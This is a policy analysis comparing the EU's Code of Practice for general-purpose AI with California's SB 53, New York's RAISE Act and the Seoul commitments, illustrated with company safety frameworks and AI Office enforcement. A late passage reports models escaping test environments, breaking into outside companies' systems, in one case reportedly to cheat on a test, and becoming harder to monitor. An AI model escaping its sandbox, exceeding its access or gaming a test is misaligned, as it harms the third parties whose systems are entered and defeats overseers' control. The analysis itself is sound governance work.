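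We can only infer how the Code applies to this case, since the full Model Reports go only to the AI Office. In the first step, a signatory would treat automated research as a possible source of loss of control. In the second, it would have to turn the finding into an estimate of harm. "Twice as fast" describes how quickly models are improving, not the probability or severity of harm, so the company would need to model how faster research could lead to people losing control, for instance because new models arrive before anyone has tested the safeguards for them. METR provided one part of such an estimate when it agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low.

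The threshold itself is a problem at the third step, because the Code requires tiers to be based on a model's capabilities and allows other metrics only in addition. A company's rate of progress is not a capability of any one model, so the "double rate" test probably could not be a tier by itself. Whether models could replace the research staff is probably a valid tier, and it could also be the tier not yet reached if Anthropic defined it separately.

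The safety margin would also have mattered, and earlier. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Because the figure was so close to the threshold and so uncertain, a signatory applying a margin should have treated the threshold as met in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes more cautiously that the July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

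In the last step, meeting the threshold would not by itself stop development. But Measure 4.2 also applies when a company can foresee that its risks will soon be unacceptable, so a determination based on future models would count. Anthropic would have to show that its safeguards were adequate for those models, including any it used only for its own research, before it went further. Its next Model Report would also have to describe how Anthropic planned to use AI to develop the model over the following six months.

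### OpenAI's account of its own practice

Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce the risk enough. This is close to Measure 4.2, which lists withholding a model first among the measures for unacceptable risks.

However, the AI Office may learn little about such cases. A company must submit a Model Report when it places a model on the market, so the AI Office might never receive one for a model the company withheld.

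OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (31 July 2026) describes how the company's practices fit the Code. It cites years of testing before release, published reports on major models, outside experts who try to make models misbehave, and cooperation with the British and American government testing bodies. It presents the Frontier Governance Framework as what connects this work to the Code. These practices are relevant, but the article gives no risk tiers, risk estimates or safety margins, so it cannot show compliance.

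The framework itself allows a better check, and much of it matches the Code closely. It covers all four specified risks and has three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the figures in the Preparedness Framework. As a safety margin, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

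OpenAI's framework appears to have three gaps. The most serious concerns harmful manipulation, for which the public text sets no tiers. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing before it. Even if that is true, OpenAI must still define tiers for a specified risk. The second gap is that OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts, while the Code requires access for independent evaluators. The third is in updates to Model Reports. The Code lets a company skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. OpenAI mentions only capabilities and skips the update unless they have changed "materially", so a model that had become more deceptive without becoming more capable might not get an updated report. The unredacted framework, which the AI Office can check,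 may fill some of these gaps.

### Whether companies still set their own limits

One objection to Commitment 4 is that each company still defines its own risk tiers. If so, the Code mainly holds companies to their own definitions, and a company with lax tiers can comply more easily than one with strict tiers.

OpenAI's tiers support this objection. Its second and third CBRN tiers repeat, almost word for word, the "High" and "Critical" thresholds for biological and chemical threats in its Preparedness Framework, which it had published before the final Code. Anthropic's changes to its research threshold show how easily a company can revise its own limits. The company added the threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025 and changed its wording again in April and July 2026. The July revision clarified that the threshold is not met if AI speeds up research while overall progress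 stays constant or slows. There may be good reasons for each change, since Anthropic admits that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize", but the company was redefining the limit as its models approached it.

A signatory must justify its risk tiers by explaining how they ensure that risks are acceptable. It must also keep its framework state of the art and record how and why each version changed. It has to send the AI Office the unredacted framework, and every unredacted update, within five business days of approval. A company that loosened a tier just before its model reached that tier would have to explain the change to a regulator.

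METR's work on Anthropic suggests that such access is valuable. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey whose sample was too small. In the autumn, METR could see that the private August report expressed less confidence than the public one, which ordinary readers could not see. Those readers also cannot fully check METR's own conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

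METR needed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks to examine one threshold at one company. The AI Office has to examine at least four risks for every signatory with a model in scope, which is one reason the Code's chairs urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. The Office also has no set figure for acceptable risk. To reject a company's risk tier, it would have to show that the tier is not "appropriate" or that the company's justification fails, and the company will usually know more about the model than the Office.

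## How the EU approach compares with those of the UK and the US

A company that sells its models worldwide would like to use one safety framework everywhere. If that framework meets the Code, the company will have done most of what California and New York require, although it will have to report some incidents faster under those states' laws. A framework written for the state laws needs much more work to meet the Code. The Seoul commitments, which the UK helped to launch, are the least demanding and have no legal force.

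### The requirements side by side

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed in December. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares both laws with the Code, the Seoul commitments and five other texts as they stood in June 2026. The entries below for the two state laws are based on that comparison.

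| | The Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Signatories with a model above 10²⁵ training operations, or a smaller one that the AI Office designates | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue of at least $500 million | As SB 53 | Companies that volunteered |
| Risks | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and any others the company identifies | CBRN, cyber-attacks and serious crimes with little human control, loss of control | As SB 53 | Severe risks, chosen by each company |
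| The framework | Full text goes to the AI Office; the public version can be a summary | Published, with redactions allowed | As SB 53 | Published |
| Independent evaluators | Required, with exceptions | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used them | As SB 53 | "As appropriate" |
| If the risk is too high | The company must hold the model back | No duty to hold it back | No duty to hold it back | The company pledges to hold it back |
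| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The American laws start at ten times the EU's computing threshold and also exclude companies with lower revenue. CSIS assessed how much difference this makes, using estimates from May 2026 by the research group Epoch AI. It found three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen more between the two thresholds. On that count, SB 53 would apply only to xAI and OpenAI. The count is probably too low, because Anthropic has published a compliance framework for SB 53 and would be unlikely to do so if the law did not apply to it. The EU still covers more models, and the AI Office can add a model below its threshold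 if it judges that the model poses systemic risk.

The laws also differ in how severe a harm must be to count. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define catastrophic risk by thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage. OpenAI uses the same two figures to define severe harm in the framework it adopted under the Code, which suggests that it wanted one definition for both the EU and the US. A single definition is convenient for OpenAI but risky in the EU, where the Code's open search for risks also covers much smaller harms.

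The EU defines reportable incidents more broadly than the RAISE Act and often sets a longer deadline. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The RAISE Act normally allows 72 hours. The simplest solution for a company is to use the EU's list of incidents and the shortest deadline that applies anywhere.

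A company that already complies with SB 53 would need to make at least these changes for the EU:

- Add harmful manipulation to its risks, and search for others that its model could pose.
- Set measurable risk tiers with safety margins, and justify them.
- Give independent evaluators access to its models, unless an exception applies.
- Send the AI Office a Model Report for each release.
- Name the people responsible for managing risk inside the company.

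The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a signatory must assign four responsibilities, and describe in its framework who holds each: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the system works. CSIS notes that many of the other texts do not require a company to appoint senior staff to oversee its framework, and suspects that industry resistance is part of the reason.

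A signatory of the Code has less to do to comply with the US state laws than a company that follows those laws has to do to comply with the Code. The signatory must publish its framework in a form that satisfies the state laws, meet their shorter deadlines, and give its Californian staff the whistleblowing notices that SB 53 requires.

### How the state laws became lighter

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was much stricter, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it would have placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found it too burdensome at the time.

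Two later bills, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, lost their most contested provisions before becoming law. California legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025, the month the Commission published the Code, but removed it from the final version. An early version of the RAISE Act also required outside evaluation, protected whistleblowers and prohibited companies from releasing high-risk models. New York dropped all three provisions. Illinois, however, kept mandatory outside evaluation in its SB 315.

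The requirements that remain in California and New York are mostly about disclosure. A company must explain how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and the public can then judge the explanation. Supporters can point out that this approach became law, unlike SB 1047, and that it does not require officials to decide how much risk is acceptable. Its weakness is that a company could publish an honest account of poor safeguards and still release its model.

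CSIS illustrates the problem using the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to selected organisations instead of releasing it publicly. CSIS argues that no authority could have forced Anthropic to do this, and that another company might have decided differently. That was true in April, but since August the European Commission has been able to ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, and can fine companies that break the rules.

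### Federal policy in the United States

The US had no federal law on frontier AI in June 2026, when the CSIS analysis ends, and the Trump administration had tried for much of the previous year to stop states from passing their own. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. That December, an executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws were "onerous". In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override state laws.

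The proposal closest to that request is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026. It would override state laws on AI development for three years. Its core rules for frontier models are much the same as those in the state laws, so a company that had prepared for SB 53 would probably not have to start again if the draft became law.

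A later Senate bill is tougher. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced it on 24 September. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or about $91 million for a violation that lasts a full year.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to evaluate their models before release. After Mythos, a senior White House official said the administration was considering a process in which developers would have to prove such models safe before releasing them. The resulting executive order, issued in June, made participation voluntary.

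The administration has been willing to compel companies to act for national security. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that blocked access to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, for anyone who was not a US citizen. This restriction was more drastic than any the EU has placed on a model under the AI Act. But the directive used export powers and did not create a general duty for developers to assess risks or justify a release. A company cannot prepare for such an order by improving its safety framework.

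### The UK's voluntary approach

The UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit in 2023 and announced the Seoul commitments with South Korea the following year, so a company that keeps its Seoul pledges has little to change in its framework for the UK. None of the nine texts that CSIS compares is a British law, and the UK's influence on them appears through the Seoul commitments.

The UK also has a public body that tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. The government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute, which CSIS takes as one sign that governments now prefer to talk about security. When a company agrees to testing, officials can examine its model closely, perhaps more closely than a written report would allow. But the Seoul commitments do not oblige companies to allow such testing, whereas the AI Act lets the AI Office request access to a model.

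Companies' record on voluntary commitments is not encouraging. CSIS cites a tracker by Project Midas that grades companies on how well they have kept the Seoul commitments. Anthropic received a B–, and the other leading developers received a C or worse. SaferAI rates the risk management of companies with published frameworks, and its highest score was 34 percent. Both groups chose their own criteria, so the exact grades matter less than the fact that even the best companies did not score very well.

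### How far the approaches have converged

CSIS concludes that governments increasingly agree on how to govern frontier models but disagree on which developers, models and harms to cover. All nine texts provide for a published safety framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation.

This agreement is real, but it is partly limited to headings, and a company that matched only the four headings would be far from meeting the Code. Under the Code, "risk assessment" means estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, comparing the result with a tier and justifying the release to a regulator. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require a company to describe its risk assessment. CSIS observes that the state laws have moved towards "narrower disclosure requirements".

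CSIS also argues that the EU and American texts developed together between the autumn of 2023 and 2025, with many of the same people involved, and disputes the idea that the EU exported its rules to America. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 before he chaired one of the Code's working groups. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was a vice-chair for the Code's transparency chapter and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after his veto. The same few companies commented on all the texts. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a computing threshold before the EU finished negotiating its own.

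The shared people and dates make it unlikely that the state laws were simply imported from Europe. The Code could still have influenced particular rules, since Newsom signed SB 53 two months after the Code appeared, and both the law and the Code tie the deadline for reporting an incident to its severity. CSIS also has a reason to play down the EU's influence, because it wants the federal government to build on the state laws and tells it not to regard them as imported European rules.

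The political disagreement between the EU and the US is wider than the difference between their texts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has so far failed to persuade President Trump to support a global agreement on AI. It cites a Financial Times report that Brussels renewed its efforts in November, after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opening for talks with Congress on global rules but expected them to take time. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

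Companies have also objected to the Code as a common standard, arguing during the drafting that mandatory independent evaluation went beyond what the AI Act requires. They have a point about the text, since the Act requires evaluation but lets a company do it internally. Bengio replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". A company that agrees with the objection can refuse to sign, as Meta did, and show by other means that it complies with the Act.

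A company may gain little by refusing to sign the Code. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers before the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects companies to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, the Office uses the Code to assess even the companies that rejected it.

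### What legal force has added in the EU

The duties in the AI Act have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, request access to a model for its own tests, require a company to reduce a risk, and ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

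The Commission calls its technical discussions with companies the "first tool of choice" and plans to use its new powers, including fines, where those discussions are not enough.

It made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, by Mätzler's account. Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them. The Commission confirmed the number publicly on 1 September, and its spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

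These requests came after a summer of alarming incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that they did this to cheat on the test they were taking. Anthropic reported that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

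In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic separate requests about the breaches. According to Uuk's summary, the questions include how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how each company has since changed its risk assessment and safeguards. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A signatory that followed the Code properly should already have much of this information on record.

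No finding against either company has followed. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Any case would have to address the AI Act's exemption for research. Both companies' models escaped during testing, and legal experts have questioned whether the Commission's powers cover that stage. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. There is a reasonable argument for this, because Article 55 itself requires testing. A company could hardly use a test as evidence that it complies with the Act and then call the same test exempt research when it goes wrong. But if the exemption covers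 such tests, the Commission would find it hard to enforce the Code's rules on models that a company is still developing or uses only in-house.

The AI Office may also have too few people. Stan put its evaluation unit at 36 staff in July. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports a slightly higher figure from Virkkunen, who told the European Parliament that over 40 of the Office's more than 140 staff were in its AI safety unit. The Code's chairs had asked for 100 in that unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the advocacy group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

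METR's review of a single threshold at Anthropic took 27.5 working weeks of staff time, which gives a rough idea of the workload. If ten companies have models in scope and each must assess four specified risks, reviews of the same depth would take 1,100 working weeks. That is about 24 people for a year, more than half of the safety unit, not counting work on new releases or incidents. The Office will probably have to examine a few cases closely and accept most of the others based on the companies' documents.

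Pour Demain and other groups, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell sent an open letter to EU leaders in November. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and the Commission to be ready to use all its powers, up to fines and removal from the market.
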